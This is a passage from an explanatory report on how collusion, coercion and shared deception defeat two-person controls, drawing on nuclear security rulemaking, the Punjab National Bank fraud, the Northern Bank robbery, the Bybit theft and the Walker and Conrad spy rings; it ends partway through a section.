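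In most of the ten nuclear thefts that Potter and Sokova list for 1992 to 1995, an employee driven by poverty stole alone. Leonid Smirnov, a longtime, trusted employee at a plant in Podolsk, took 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium over about five months in 1992. Police caught him at the railway station during an unrelated investigation. But these cases include only thieves who were caught, many of them amateurs who tried to sell to undercover agents. An organised group of insiders would probably be better at avoiding detection. In other industries, groups committed about a tenth of the crimes in one database.

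Institutions also have reasons to overlook insiders. The Soviet Union designed its nuclear security to stop outsiders, and theft by an insider was "virtually unthinkable", according to the National Intelligence Council's *Annual Report to Congress* (2002). Bunn and Sagan observe that organisations that regard their staff as a screened elite keep praising everyone's loyalty, and managers come to believe it. These managers find a conspiracy even harder to imagine than a lone insider, because the screening would have to fail for several people.

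Experts in the survey named operators' worries about expense and disruption as the main obstacle to stricter rules. Planners can guard against a lone insider fairly cheaply by putting a second person in the room, but they have no equally cheap defense against two insiders who work together. The survey also found that incidents prompt change more than anything else does, and all but three respondents rated incidents in other countries as a major cause of their own country's reforms. A plot as secret and disputed as the one in Chelyabinsk is unlikely to prompt such reforms.

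International guidance from the period also tended to describe insiders one at a time. Schouten (2019), in *NC3 Insider Threats*, summarises the 2008 guide of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the edition in force when the experts answered. The guide sorted insiders by motive, by whether they would act or only pass on information, and by willingness to use violence. The IAEA's definition of a threat covered an "individual or individuals", so it did not rule out groups. The agency revised the guide in 2020, so the 2008 wording is evidence of what planners were working from in 2012 but not of what the agency now advises on collusion.

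Bunn and Sagan objected that the 2008 definitions of an insider required malice, so Y-12's guards would not have counted. The guards presumably wanted to look good, and none is known to have wished the site harm, but they left the Energy Department with exercise results it could not trust.

### The shelved two-person rule

In the United States, even a two-person rule, an inexpensive safeguard against a lone insider, has met resistance. The Energy Department, which owns Y-12, has had one for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses private plants, has never imposed a comprehensive one, according to Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists. In 2011, the NRC staff proposed requiring two qualified and authorized people to be present when anyone moved sensitive material, sealed a container or took an inventory. The staff estimated that the rule would cost $165,000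 for the three most sensitive plants, two that made fuel for naval reactors and one, still under construction, that was to make plutonium fuel. It would cost about $550,000 in total for eight less sensitive facilities.

Plant operators said they were concerned about the two-person provision's impact, and two commissioners, Kristine Svinicki and William Magwood, questioned its value and voted to remove it. They were outvoted in 2012, but the commission told the staff either to analyse the proposal under the backfit rule, which governs new demands on existing plants, or to explain why that rule did not apply. The staff replied that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had not applied the backfit rule to earlier accounting regulations. In May 2013 the commissioners refused to publish the proposal. According to the NRC's *Draft Final Rule* (2018), they told the staff either to do the analysis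 or to leave the two-person provision for a future rulemaking, and the staff removed the provision.

Lyman goes too far in arguing that nobody can sensibly put a number on the benefit of preventing the theft of a bomb's worth of material, because a break-even estimate needs only a rough figure for the damage. If such a theft would do $100 billion of damage, a two-person rule costing $165,000 pays for itself by lowering the chance of a theft by about 1 in 600,000. It is harder to estimate how often the second person would stop a colleague. Lyman concedes that the rule could not fully protect against conspiracies, though it would make theft more complicated even for a small group.

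The staff submitted a final version of the package, without the provision, in October 2018. It had an estimated one-time cost of $3.6 million across all licensees and $348,000 a year after that. The commissioners rejected it in April 2019 and ended the whole effort. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public notice of the decision, *Amendments to Material Control and Accounting Regulations* (2019), gives no reason beyond the vote. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* reports that the NRC dropped three more proposed security rules in February 2026, citing among other reasons an executive order from President Trump on reforming the agency.

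## Preparer and approver in the Punjab National Bank fraud, 2011–2018

The NRC would not require two-person control for nuclear material, but it is routine in banks, where an employee called the maker enters a commitment and another, the checker, releases it. Someone else should then match the messages the bank sent to other banks against the commitments in its own accounts, which should catch anything the maker and checker let through together. At one Mumbai branch of Punjab National Bank (PNB), a large state-controlled lender, these controls all failed for about six years, leaving the bank facing losses of about $2 billion.

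### How a guarantee should leave the bank

The fraud used letters of undertaking, in which a bank promises to repay a customer's loan from a foreign bank if the customer does not. An Indian jeweller importing diamonds might borrow abroad, where interest rates are lower, to pay the supplier. The foreign bank relies on the Indian bank's promise when it makes the loan.

PNB managers described the proper procedure to Indian police. District Judge Sam Goozée, in *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi*, summarised their statements in 2021, when India was seeking the extradition of the jeweller Nirav Modi from Britain:

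1. The importer applies, with invoices and shipping documents.
2. The head of the branch approves the guarantee if it fits within the importer's credit limit. An importer without a sufficient limit must deposit 110 percent of the amount in cash.
3. Foreign exchange staff send the guarantee over SWIFT, the network that banks use to message each other.
4. At the same time they enter it in the core banking system, the bank's own ledger, and charge the importer a commission.
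5. The foreign bank releases the loan. If the importer fails to repay it on the due date, PNB must.

The foreign bank relied on the SWIFT message, while PNB's managers relied on the ledger. PNB had not linked the two systems, so staff had to enter each guarantee separately in both. If they sent one over SWIFT but left it out of the ledger, PNB owed money that its managers did not know about.

### What staff at the branch allegedly did

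Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager, joined the foreign exchange desk at PNB's Brady House branch in April 2010. The branch issued its first fake guarantees to Modi's firms, worth $15.5 million, in March 2011. Onmanorama's *Lapses at many levels of bank led to huge PNB fraud* (2018) takes these dates from a 162-page internal PNB report that Reuters reviewed. By the time Shetty retired on May 31, 2017, the branch had sent 1,208 guarantees for Modi's firms, nearly four a week, without entering them in the ledger.

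The firms had repaid most of the loans backed by the guarantees, apparently by taking out new ones. When PNB discovered the fraud, 150 guarantees were outstanding, all issued from February to May 2017. They totaled 6,498 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), or about $1 billion. The average guarantee was more than 170 times the 2.5 million rupees that Shetty should have been able to approve alone. PNB's investigators found that Shetty had unlimited approval powers but did not explain how he got them. The bank should have earned 237 crore rupees in commission on the 150 guarantees but collected less than eight crore.

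The three firms had only current accounts at the branch, with no approved credit limit. A PNB manager traced the loans behind eight of the guarantees and found that the firms had used all the money to settle earlier loans instead of paying suppliers. Goozée called the structure "Ponzi-like". It could continue only as long as someone at the desk kept issuing guarantees. Staff allegedly did similar favours for the firms of Modi's uncle, Mehul Choksi. The Pioneer reported that the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal investigators, put that part of the fraud at more than 7,080 crore rupees.

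Prosecutors say Shetty issued those eight guarantees with Manoj Kharat, a junior employee, between February 9 and 14, 2017. According to the prosecution's account in RawLaw's *K.V. Brahmaji Rao* (2025), they did this without applications, documents or approval, and kept the guarantees out of the ledger to avoid detection. The Quint reported that the CBI's first charge sheet named 12 bank officials, including the chief manager Bechhu Tiwari, the manager Yashwant Joshi and the officer Praful Sawant. ThePrint reported that the CBI also charged an internal auditor, Mohinder Kumar, in the Choksi case.

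The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, began asking PNB in October 2016 how it issued such guarantees. The CBI alleges that the then chief executive, Usha Ananthasubramanian, and other senior officials knew of the fraud and misled the RBI, The Week (2018) reported. If all these charges are true, the conspiracy included the preparer, the people who should have approved the work, and an auditor, so a further signature from inside the branch would have added little protection.

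### How it came out after Shetty retired

Replacing one custodian with someone new should interrupt collusion. Shetty's retirement did, but only after almost eight months, because the last guarantees ran for about 350 days and the earliest of them was not due until January 25, 2018.

Supriya Sakhare took over Shetty's import work, supervised by Joshi. In October and November 2017, on Joshi's instructions, she issued six more guarantees to Modi's firms. Dinesh Bhardwaj, an assistant general manager, approved the first on condition that the firm deposit the full amount in cash. Sakhare said she issued the other five without his approval and could not enter the guarantees in the ledger until January 11, apparently because of software errors. She told police that in December Joshi said Modi had asked the branch to keep issuing guarantees outside the ledger, as Shetty had done, and to stop asking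 for deposits. This worried her, but Goozée, in summarizing her statement, mentions no report to anyone senior.

On January 16, Joshi spoke to Bhardwaj about requests for another $50.6 million in guarantees. Bhardwaj wanted a full cash deposit. The firms replied that they had used a "revolving buyers credit facility" for years, and that without new guarantees they would default on the old loans. PNB could find no record of this facility. In a letter to 30 other banks, published by BOOM, PNB said that the firms' claim had alerted it to a problem and that it had then traced its own SWIFT messages.

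PNB complained to the CBI on January 29, after Modi and Choksi had left India. The complaint covered only the eight guarantees from early February 2017, worth about $44 million. On February 14, PNB told the stock exchanges that the fraud totaled 11,394 crore rupees, according to ISAS's *The Punjab National Bank Fraud in India* (2018). The RBI put it at $1.77 billion, and later estimates were higher.

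Kharat, the colleague who allegedly issued guarantees with Shetty, is not known to have helped expose the fraud. The CBI accuses Joshi of joining the conspiracy, yet Joshi took the new requests to the manager who stopped them. Joshi may have had no choice, lacking Shetty's approval powers.

### Collusion, shared passwords or neglect

The best evidence of deliberate concealment concerns Shetty. Ravindra Hindelkar, who worked for one of Modi's companies, told police that he used to deliver original documents to Shetty and return four to seven days later to take away the bank's set. That is hard to explain as an oversight. In the weeks before he retired, Shetty also sent 22 emails about large Modi transactions from a personal Yahoo account, 18 of them around midnight.

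The CBI alleges that Shetty took a bribe of more than one crore rupees, roughly $150,000, in connection with credit for one of Choksi's firms (Jain, 2018, *Mehul Choksi firms paid bribes to PNB officials; CBI files charge sheet*). NDTV reported that the CBI later charged Shetty and his wife in connection with assets it said they could not explain, worth 2.63 crore rupees, or about 1/5,000 of the amount of the fraud. Shetty's lawyer has said his client is not guilty.

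If this evidence stands up, it shows a deal between Shetty and the customers, but not between preparer and approver, and there may have been no real approver. According to court papers described by Firstpost, Shetty had passwords that let him both send and approve a SWIFT message, and in at least some instances a more junior official could do the same. Oman Observer's *Officials illegally accessed Level-5 SWIFT password, shared with firm* (2018) reports that Shetty told investigators he had obtained a high-level password without authority and shared it with colleagues and with directors of Modi's company. When one person holds both passwords, the two checks always fail together, and nobody else needs to agree. Kharat could have been a conspirator, a junior who typed what his boss dictated, or someone whose login was used with little involvement from him.

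With more than 1,200 guarantees issued, it is hard to believe that an honest approver simply never looked. PNB's investigators found it "incomprehensible" that the branch staff noticed nothing. Shared drift makes this easier to understand, because after several years guarantees without paperwork may have become the normal way to serve Modi's firms. Five went out without Bhardwaj's approval even after Shetty had left.

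Neglect outside the desk is well documented. PNB's rules required someone to compare the SWIFT logs with the ledger every day, and the bank's investigators thought this alone would have "nailed the whole act" at an early stage. In early 2017 the branch was issuing about ten unrecorded guarantees a week, so a few days of honest comparison should have been enough to expose the fraud. The branch was also supposed to report on these comparisons to a regional office every month. In 2017 the office received two of the 12 reports and still certified that the branch was complying.

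Senior inspectors visited the branch ten times between 2010 and 2017 and reported nothing adverse. If each visit had an independent 50% chance of catching the missing paperwork, the chance that all ten would miss it was about 1 in 1,000. The inspectors probably shared a blind spot, most likely the ledger, which did not show that anything was missing. This does not excuse the regional office, which must have known that it was missing ten reports.

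The regional office also had less reason to probe a branch that was doing so well. Brady House handled $3.3 billion of import and export business in the year to March 2017, 50 percent more than two years earlier, largely because of Modi's firms. Shetty stayed for seven years although PNB's limit was three, and the bank issued three transfer orders but carried out none. According to The Wire's *RBI Spotted a Bunch of Leaky Holes at PNB*, a later central bank inspection found that internal auditors had not commented on staff who overstayed, although PNB's policy required them to. Audit findings that did reach the branch could go unanswered. In 2016 ten officers, including Shetty, signed a memo about 18 outstanding findings.

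In its report, PNB blamed 54 officials, from clerks to heads of regional offices. The CBI had charged eight of them. PNB did not say in the report whether those who failed to monitor the branch knew about the fraud. The known facts fit a small group of conspirators and a much larger number of people who had stopped checking, though nobody has yet established how many conspirators there were.

Modi's lawyers argued that there was no fraud to detect. They said that PNB had knowingly given the firms a largely unsecured credit facility, that its most senior people knew about it, and that the firms had repaid on time until the bank abruptly changed its terms. The CBI's allegation that the chief executive knew about the dealings gives this some support. But knowing about a facility is different from authorising it, and the firms could not produce any approval when PNB asked. The argument also doesn't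 explain why an authorised guarantee would be missing from the ledger. Goozée thought the only reasonable explanation was that someone wanted to mislead the bank.

### The trials and extraditions

Modi accepted at a meeting with PNB in February 2018 that the firms had obtained the guarantees, so the dispute is about dishonesty and who agreed to what. Goozée concluded that Modi, Shetty, Joshi and others had acted together to defraud the bank. That conclusion is less than a conviction, because an extradition judge has to decide only whether a court could convict on one possible view of the evidence. Goozée relied heavily on statements to Indian police, acknowledged that there might be no direct evidence of an agreement between Modi and bank officials, and left much of the rival account to be decided at a trial in India. Modi did not testify and denies wrongdoing.

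British police arrested Modi in March 2019, and he has been in custody since. The High Court dismissed his appeal in *Modi v Government of India*, where Stuart-Smith (2022) put the bank's loss at more than £700 million. In March 2026 the court refused to reopen the case, according to Three Raymond Buildings (2026), the chambers of the barristers who represented India.

Modi then went to the European Court of Human Rights. In early July, *Endgame for Nirav Modi, extradition likely* (Singh, 2026) reported that the court had refused to intervene and that no legal options remained. Three weeks later, India's foreign ministry said proceedings in Britain were still under way, and ANI's *Nirav Modi Extradition to Follow UK Judicial Process* (2026) described Modi as still pursuing remedies at the European court. Both reports could be accurate if the court refused only an emergency order. Indian news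 reports still called Modi a fugitive in late September.

Choksi has been in a Belgian jail since April 2025. *India renews Choksi extradition push* (Raj, 2026) reports that he was still there in early September 2026, although Belgium's top court had rejected his final appeal in December 2025. On September 29, the CBI announced that the United Arab Emirates had deported Sandeep Mistry, a Modi associate accused of running shell companies (Prokerala, 2026, *CBI secures deportation of Nirav Modi case accused Sandeep Mistry from UAE*). No Indian court is known to have convicted any of the bank's staff over the guarantees.

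### What Indian regulators changed

In a statement on February 20, 2018, the RBI disclosed that it had confidentially warned banks about misuse of SWIFT at least three times since August 2016 (RBI 2018). All 150 outstanding guarantees were issued after the first warning. The RBI also made its safeguards compulsory, with deadlines, and appointed a committee under Y. H. Malegam, a former member of its board, to examine bank fraud and the effectiveness of audits.

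Three weeks later, RBI's *Discontinuance of Letters of Undertaking (LoUs) and Letters of Comfort (LoCs)* (2018) banned letters of undertaking for import credit, the product that Modi's firms had used. Banks could still issue letters of credit and ordinary guarantees, and an official who could send unrecorded SWIFT messages might misuse those.

The new controls dealt with that weakness more directly. Banks had to link SWIFT to their ledgers so that transactions pass between the two automatically. Staff who entered or authorised ledger transactions could no longer operate SWIFT, and someone independent had to compare the two sets of records. Payments above a threshold needed an extra approval. The automatic link is probably the best of these protections against collusion, because it does not depend on one colleague's willingness to challenge another. Separating the two groups forces a conspirator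 to recruit someone else, provided staff don't share passwords. The extra approver is the weakest addition, since PNB already had several people who were supposed to approve or check guarantees.

Other banks had similar gaps. The RBI assessed 50 major banks and sent notices to 49 for failing to follow its directions. In early 2019 it fined 36 of them a total of 710 million rupees, about $10 million.

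PNB was also slow to change. The government dismissed two of the bank's executive directors in 2018. PNB sent notices demanding an explanation to more than 70 current and former employees, but had not concluded any of the cases by late that year. The Wire also reports that the board's audit committee had not revised the scope of its audits to take account of the fraud. In August 2018, seven months after PNB's first complaint to the CBI, the RBI sent the bank a notice for failing to comply with the controls on SWIFT.

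## Approvers coerced or deceived at the same time: Northern Bank and Bybit

The employees charged in the Punjab National Bank case allegedly chose to take part, but honest custodians can also fail together if someone threatens or deceives all of them at once. In Belfast in 2004, robbers held the families of two Northern Bank employees hostage and made the men empty the bank's vault. In 2025, three executives of Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, approved a transfer that looked routine but sent about $1.5 billion to North Korean hackers.

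### The Belfast vault

Northern Bank kept cash for its 95 branches and hundreds of cash machines in a vault beneath its Belfast headquarters. It took two employees to open the vault. On Monday, December 20, 2004, they were Kevin McMullan, an assistant manager in his mid-30s, and Chris Ward, a 23-year-old who worked under him.

The night before, men dressed as police officers had come to McMullan's home in County Down and said that a relative had died in a car crash. Once inside, they put a gun to his head, blindfolded his wife and drove her to a forest. Other gang members held Ward's parents, his brother and his brother's girlfriend in west Belfast. The gang said it would kill the men's families if either man refused to help or raised the alarm, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *$42 Million Bank Robbery in Northern Ireland*.

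Both men went to work around noon. At about 6 p.m., after the bank had closed, one of them carried a bag containing about £1 million to a robber waiting in a nearby street. The gang used this to test whether anyone had alerted the police. When no police appeared, the gang drove a van to the bank's secure vehicle entrance. The robbers stayed outside throughout, while McMullan and Ward entered the codes for two doors and sent out the cash. The van returned for a second load about an hour later.

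The bank's guards saw part of this without realising what it was. McMullan testified that he and Ward had disguised the money as rubbish, and that a guard came over to chat while McMullan stood beside two trolleys holding millions of pounds. According to The Independent's *Man cleared of £26.5m bank robbery* (2008), the gang had told him he would have to be "a fantastic actor". The guards knew McMullan as a manager, so his presence probably reassured them. Constables on patrol also reported nothing unusual, according to Crime+Investigation.

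The police heard about the robbery only after 11 p.m., about three hours after the van had left, when McMullan's wife walked out of the forest to a farmhouse, suffering from hypothermia. Ward called the police at about the same time, on the gang's instructions. Neither custodian had raised the alarm while the gang was removing the money, about £26.5 million.

In their guide for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Bunn and Sagan point out that no background check can stop people from acting to protect their families. They cite an earlier study of major crimes that found coercing people by threatening their families often succeeds.

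### Coerced or complicit?

In February 2005 the Independent Monitoring Commission, which the British and Irish governments had set up to oversee the paramilitary ceasefires, concluded that the robbers had coerced both employees. The Irish Times' *International Monitoring Commission* reports this finding and the commission's conclusion that the Provisional IRA was responsible, which the IRA denied. The police arrested Ward nine months later.

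Prosecutors alleged that Ward was the gang's inside man and that the kidnapping of his family was a sham. At the start of the trial in September 2008, they said he had made last-minute changes to the key-holders' rota so that he would be on duty on the day of the raid (The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears*). They also relied on his conduct before and during the raid and on discrepancies in his statements to police. Gordon Kerr, who led the prosecution, conceded that the case was circumstantial but said the evidence left no reasonable possibility of an innocent explanation (The Irish Times' *Bank official helped gang in €31m raid, court told*).

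A month later the case collapsed. The Irish Times' *Northern Bank robbery case collapses in Belfast* reported that Kerr told the court the rota was an essential part of the case and that differences over it had arisen during the trial. The prosecution accepted that managers had made the change by chance. The judge found Ward not guilty on all three counts and called the decision to stop the case "fully justified and proper".

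The prosecution's difficulty was that the gang's threats would make an innocent employee behave like an accomplice. The court watched security footage of both men gathering boxes of cash, but a coerced employee would have done the same. Staying calm and not calling the police were equally consistent with coercion. McMullan did all these things, and he appeared at the trial as a witness. The gang evidently knew a good deal about the bank, but it could have learned this from another employee or by following the staff.

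The rota mattered so much because it came before the threats. It would be hard to explain innocently why an employee had arranged to be on duty for the robbery, but managers could have put an employee there by chance. Without the rota, prosecutors had little that pointed to Ward more than to McMullan. Ward's solicitor said that the police had held Ward longer than they had ever held anyone else in Northern Ireland. No court has convicted anyone of carrying out the robbery.

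### The Bybit transfer

Bybit kept some of its customers' ether, a cryptocurrency, in a cold wallet, an account whose keys stay offline. Several people each had to sign with their own key to move money out of it. On February 21, 2025, Bybit was making a scheduled transfer from this wallet to a hot wallet, which stays online for everyday withdrawals. Chief executive Ben Zhou and two other executives had to approve the transfer, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer as *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025).

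They did so through a web page run by an outside provider, Safe. Attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page. It showed the signers the transfer they expected, but the instruction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reported that forensic investigators found all three signers' computers had received the same altered page. The change was two days old and affected only transactions from Bybit and one other account, so Safe's other customers had little chance of noticing it.

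Zhou approved the transfer from home in Singapore. Thirty minutes later the chief financial officer called to say that the ether was gone. None of the signers is known to have questioned the transfer before it went through, and the theft was discovered because the money had moved. In a statement that day, Bybit (2025) put the loss at more than 400,000 ether and related tokens, worth over $1.5 billion. Five days later the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) puts the loss at $1.44 billion and ranks the theft as the largest in cryptocurrency to date.

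The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) published the wallet team's statement that outside researchers had found no vulnerabilities in its source code or in the contracts, the programs that hold the money. Bybit (2025) said that investigators had found no compromise of its infrastructure and that the attackers had managed to "totally deceive signers". Both statements can be true, because the weak point was a page that the wallet team supplied and Bybit trusted. *The Audit Gap* notes that auditors had examined the contract but not the approval interface.

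Fooling the signers through a shared page was much easier than identifying every signer, infecting each one's device and tricking them all, which is what early commentary in The Block assumed the hackers must have done. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of fooling any one signer, the attacker would fool three independent signers 1 time in 1,000, but would fool three who rely on the same page 1 time in 10. Adding signers would not lower the second figure, which is the floor in the common-cause formula.

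Each signer approved the transaction on a hardware device, which holds the key and has its own small display, so the falsified page was not their only source of information. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, said in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that they signed without verifying the full details on the device. Zhou, who signed last, gave a similar account of his own part, according to CertiK, a security company. So besides seeing the same falsified page, the signers seem to have shared a habit of trusting the page and approving on the device without fully checking its display.

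The habit is understandable because wallets often present the data to be signed in a form few people can read. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) found that users misunderstood raw signing data and were sometimes overconfident. But similar thefts from the exchange WazirX and the lending platform Radiant had shown the danger in the preceding seven months. Zhou told The New York Times that he should have paid more attention to the company's defences.

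### One attacker or one tool

The Belfast gang had to reach each custodian separately, so every extra key-holder would have meant another household to study, seize and guard. At Bybit the attackers altered a web page, which takes about the same work whether three people read it or thirty. Another custodian who used the same page would therefore have made little difference.

Replacing one custodian would not have helped at Bybit, since the replacement would have read the same page. In Belfast, the robbers would have been one key-holder short if a colleague whose family was safe had taken Ward's place that Monday. The gang had to choose its hostages on Sunday night, so it needed to know who would be on duty the next day. Drawing key-holders by lot each morning would have forced it to guess or to seize many more families. Staff would have disliked the unpredictable shifts, but Ward would have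 been spared the suspicion that he had arranged his own shift.

A coerced custodian, unlike a deceived one, knows that something is wrong and could warn others, for example with a duress code, which appears to work normally but silently alerts the police. Using the code would also leave a record made at the time, the kind of evidence missing at Ward's trial. But McMullan and Ward believed that an alarm could kill their families, and the test run with £1 million would have made them more afraid of using one. In 2009 a gang in Dublin took hostages to force a junior Bank of Ireland employee to bring out €7.6 million, and the justice minister complained that the bank had not followed established protocols.

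If a time delay had kept all but a normal evening's cash in Northern Bank's vault until the next morning, the gang would have had to hold the families for a second night. Other people would have had more time to notice, but the hostages would have been in danger for longer. The bank would also have had to plan its cash deliveries a day ahead in the busiest week of the year.

A delay would have stopped the Bybit theft only if someone had used it to inspect the pending instruction, because the theft came to light only when the money went missing. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) faults the company for lacking both independent verification before approval and live monitoring of how people signed. Bybit did have an AI system to flag suspicious withdrawals, but such systems can struggle when authorised people have approved a transaction that looks normal. Waiting a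 day before carrying out any instruction that changes who controls a wallet would have caused little disruption, because such changes are rarely urgent. Delaying every transfer would have forced the exchange to keep more money in its hot wallet, which is easier to rob.

The delay is more useful when a theft is hard to reverse. Northern Bank could replace its own banknotes, which made much of the haul difficult to spend. When Communications of the ACM reported on the Bybit theft, investigators had recovered or frozen only $40 million, less than 3 percent of the money taken.

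A third approver in another city, whose family the gang had not seized, might have asked why a van was collecting cash after hours. That person would have needed the bank's collection schedule to check the answer, because McMullan had already talked his way past a guard. The bank would have had to staff the post every evening. An approver who suspected a kidnapping would also have had to decide whether refusing might get a hostage killed. The families are safer if robbers know about the third approver in advance, because the robbers then have much less to gain by seizing two key-holders.

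Bybit already had three approvers, one of them at home in Singapore. The distance between them did not help, because all three relied on the same web page. A fourth approver would have helped only by using different software to read the instruction.

**A separate display** would have done nothing for McMullan and Ward, who knew what was happening. At Bybit it was probably the best protection available, and the signers already had a version of it. Using it mostly takes time. If three signers each spent ten minutes checking a transfer, a thousand transfers would take 500 hours in total, which is trivial compared with losing $1.5 billion.

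The display has to be readable as well as separate. In a controlled experiment, *What I Sign Is Not What I See* compared an ordinary wallet with one that explained transactions more clearly, and concluded that the clearer explanations improved usability and security. On Safe's altered page, though, a clearer explanation would only have made the deception more convincing. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes that independent signers each work out the effects of the exact instruction they are signing instead of relying on a display. It compares this with a European payments rule that ties each approval code to a specific amount and payee and invalidates the code if either changes.

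Bybit completed nine security audits within a month of the theft and later adopted more than 50 new measures, according to its *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025). Security experts now supervise each authorization from start to finish. How much that helps depends on whether the experts check the instruction itself or look at the same screen as the signers.

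## Intelligence custodians who recruited or shielded colleagues

Spies inside the US armed forces found partners through friendship, family loyalty and money, whereas the Belfast robbers had to take hostages to control two custodians. John Walker of the Navy and Clyde Conrad of the Army each belonged to a ring that lasted about 17 years and kept operating after its leader retired. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who leaked secret documents in 2022 and 2023, had no known accomplices, but three supervisors who knew of warning signs withheld them from the officials who could have acted.

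### The Walker ring

Walker was a warrant officer who worked on the Navy's coded communications. To read them, the Soviet Union needed the keys, the regularly changed settings for the Navy's cipher machines. In late 1967 Walker copied the next month's key, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered it for sale. According to The Virginian-Pilot (2020), he left with an envelope of cash and an arrangement to bring more material.

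Walker needed continuing access to keys to sell them, but he retired in 1976, according to USNI News (2014). By then his friend Jerry Whitworth, another Navy communications specialist, was stealing keys too. Whitworth had begun spying in 1974, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The ‘Walker Family Spy Ring’*. He went on to supply most of the code information that the ring passed to the Soviets, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Walker Family Spy Ring*.

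John Walker's older brother Arthur, a retired lieutenant commander, also joined in 1981 and passed on information from a defence contractor in Virginia. John's son Michael enlisted in the Navy and stole documents from the aircraft carrier Nimitz. WRVO (2014) reported an FBI estimate that John compromised at least a million classified messages. He made an estimated $1 million from the Soviets.

Walker reduced the risk of being reported by recruiting people who would have found it painful to turn him in. Michael would have had to send his father to prison, and Arthur his brother. The recruits mainly gave Walker access he no longer had, and he is not known to have chosen any of them for a role in monitoring him.

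Walker could not entirely rely on Whitworth. In 1984 an anonymous writer sent the FBI letters offering to expose a spy ring in return for immunity, then broke off contact. Investigators later concluded that the writer was Whitworth. After ten years of spying, he could not safely report Walker without immunity.

Barbara Walker, John's former wife, exposed the ring by going to the FBI, according to Station HYPO, a website on the history of naval codebreaking. No Navy colleague is known to have helped expose it. The FBI arrested John Walker in May 1985 and soon had the other three members in custody. Agents found 129 documents, all stolen by Michael, in the last package John left for the Soviets. It also held letters that referred to the other members by code names, which investigators easily worked out.

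Walker then pleaded guilty and agreed to testify against his friend Whitworth in exchange for a lighter sentence for Michael. Whitworth received 365 years in prison, and Arthur received three life terms plus 40 years.

### Two-person control of the keys

The Navy put its key material under two-person control after Walker's arrest, according to Boyd, a reader commenting on a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2005). Boyd, who was serving at the time, remembered the change as a "scheduling nightmare" because everyone was divided into two groups. Presumably each group could open only one of two locks, so every shift needed someone from both. This is one person's recollection, and it does not establish what the rules were when Walker began copying keys.

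Dividing the staff in this way is stricter than requiring any two people. If five of ten custodians hold one combination and five hold the other, only 25 of the 45 possible pairs can open the safe. Commanders could also prevent close friends from opening it together by putting them in the same group.

Such a rule would have made it much harder for Walker or Whitworth to copy keys alone. It would not have covered Arthur's papers at the contractor or any documents on the Nimitz that Michael could reach without opening the key safe.

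### The Conrad ring

Conrad, a sergeant first class, was custodian of the war plans for the Army's 8th Infantry Division at Bad Kreuznach in West Germany. The plans described how the division would fight a Soviet invasion. Colleagues of every rank liked and trusted him, and they called him "Mr. Plans" (Quinn, 2013, *Clyde Conrad arrested for espionage, August 23, 1988*).

The ring grew as recruits brought in others, according to *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019), which relies mainly on books by investigators for its account. In 1971 Hungarian military intelligence recruited Zoltan Szabo, a Hungarian-born US Army sergeant. By 1975 Szabo had recruited Conrad with money and flattery. Conrad later recruited Roderick Ramsay, a younger sergeant in the same section, and Ramsay recruited others without telling Conrad. Two Hungarian-born doctors living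 in Sweden carried stolen documents to Hungarian intelligence in their medical bags.

Conrad first asked Ramsay to photograph people he was meeting and to carry money across a border, and only later to take classified documents. Each request was only slightly worse than the last. Once Ramsay understood what he was part of, he could not report Conrad without explaining what he had already done. Several missile officers at Malmstrom were in a milder version of the same position after accepting a hint on a test. Ramsay in turn looked for soldiers to recruit who used drugs, since they were already breaking rules and had something to hide.

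Unlike Walker, Conrad recruited inside his own office. Ramsay became responsible for accounting for every classified document in the plans section, so an inspector checking for missing documents would have had to start with records kept by one of the people stealing them. It is unclear whether the Army had a two-person rule for the section's vault, but Conrad and Ramsay could have satisfied one together.

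#### The colleagues who said no

Investigators found at least four colleagues whom Conrad had invited to join an illegal moneymaking scheme, none of whom had reported the approach. One explained that he "just figured that Old Clyde had something going", like almost everyone else in the Army at the time. Black-market trading was common, and soldiers despised "snitches". Nobody offered them a reward for reporting, and they may not have realised that the scheme was espionage.

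Four people are too few to show how soldiers in general would have behaved. Even if half of all soldiers would have reported Conrad, there was a 1 in 16 chance that four chosen at random would all keep quiet. Conrad also looked for people who needed money and had shown that they would break rules, so the four were not a random sample.

Another sign was that both men spent more than a sergeant's pay could cover. Conrad showed friends a collection of gold coins, bought his daughters designer clothes and bragged about his wealth, and Ramsay could spend $1,000 in a night.

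#### Rotation and background checks

Routine rotation might have interrupted the ring. The Army normally moved troops out of Germany after three years, but Conrad spent about 16 of his 20 years of service overseas. He served three short tours in the United States, and each ended early at his request. Many of his supervisors used their influence to keep him because he knew the plans better than anyone. Punjab National Bank likewise left Gokulnath Shetty in the same post for seven years despite a three-year limit.

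The other measure was the background check. The Army granted Conrad a top-secret clearance after a check in 1978, when he had been working with Szabo for about three years. Its rules required another check every five years, but it never did one before he retired in 1985. The Senate intelligence committee concluded that the process had "failed dismally". A second check might have found the unexplained money, although the first had missed his spying.

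Rotating custodians, even on schedule, works less well against a recruiter than against a lone thief, because recruits who stay behind can keep stealing. When Walker left the Navy, Whitworth still had access, and Conrad could go on using soldiers who remained in the Army. After retiring, Conrad paid one of them a five-figure sum, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-GI Seized as Top Spy in Ring Selling NATO Secrets*.

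#### How the Army learned of it

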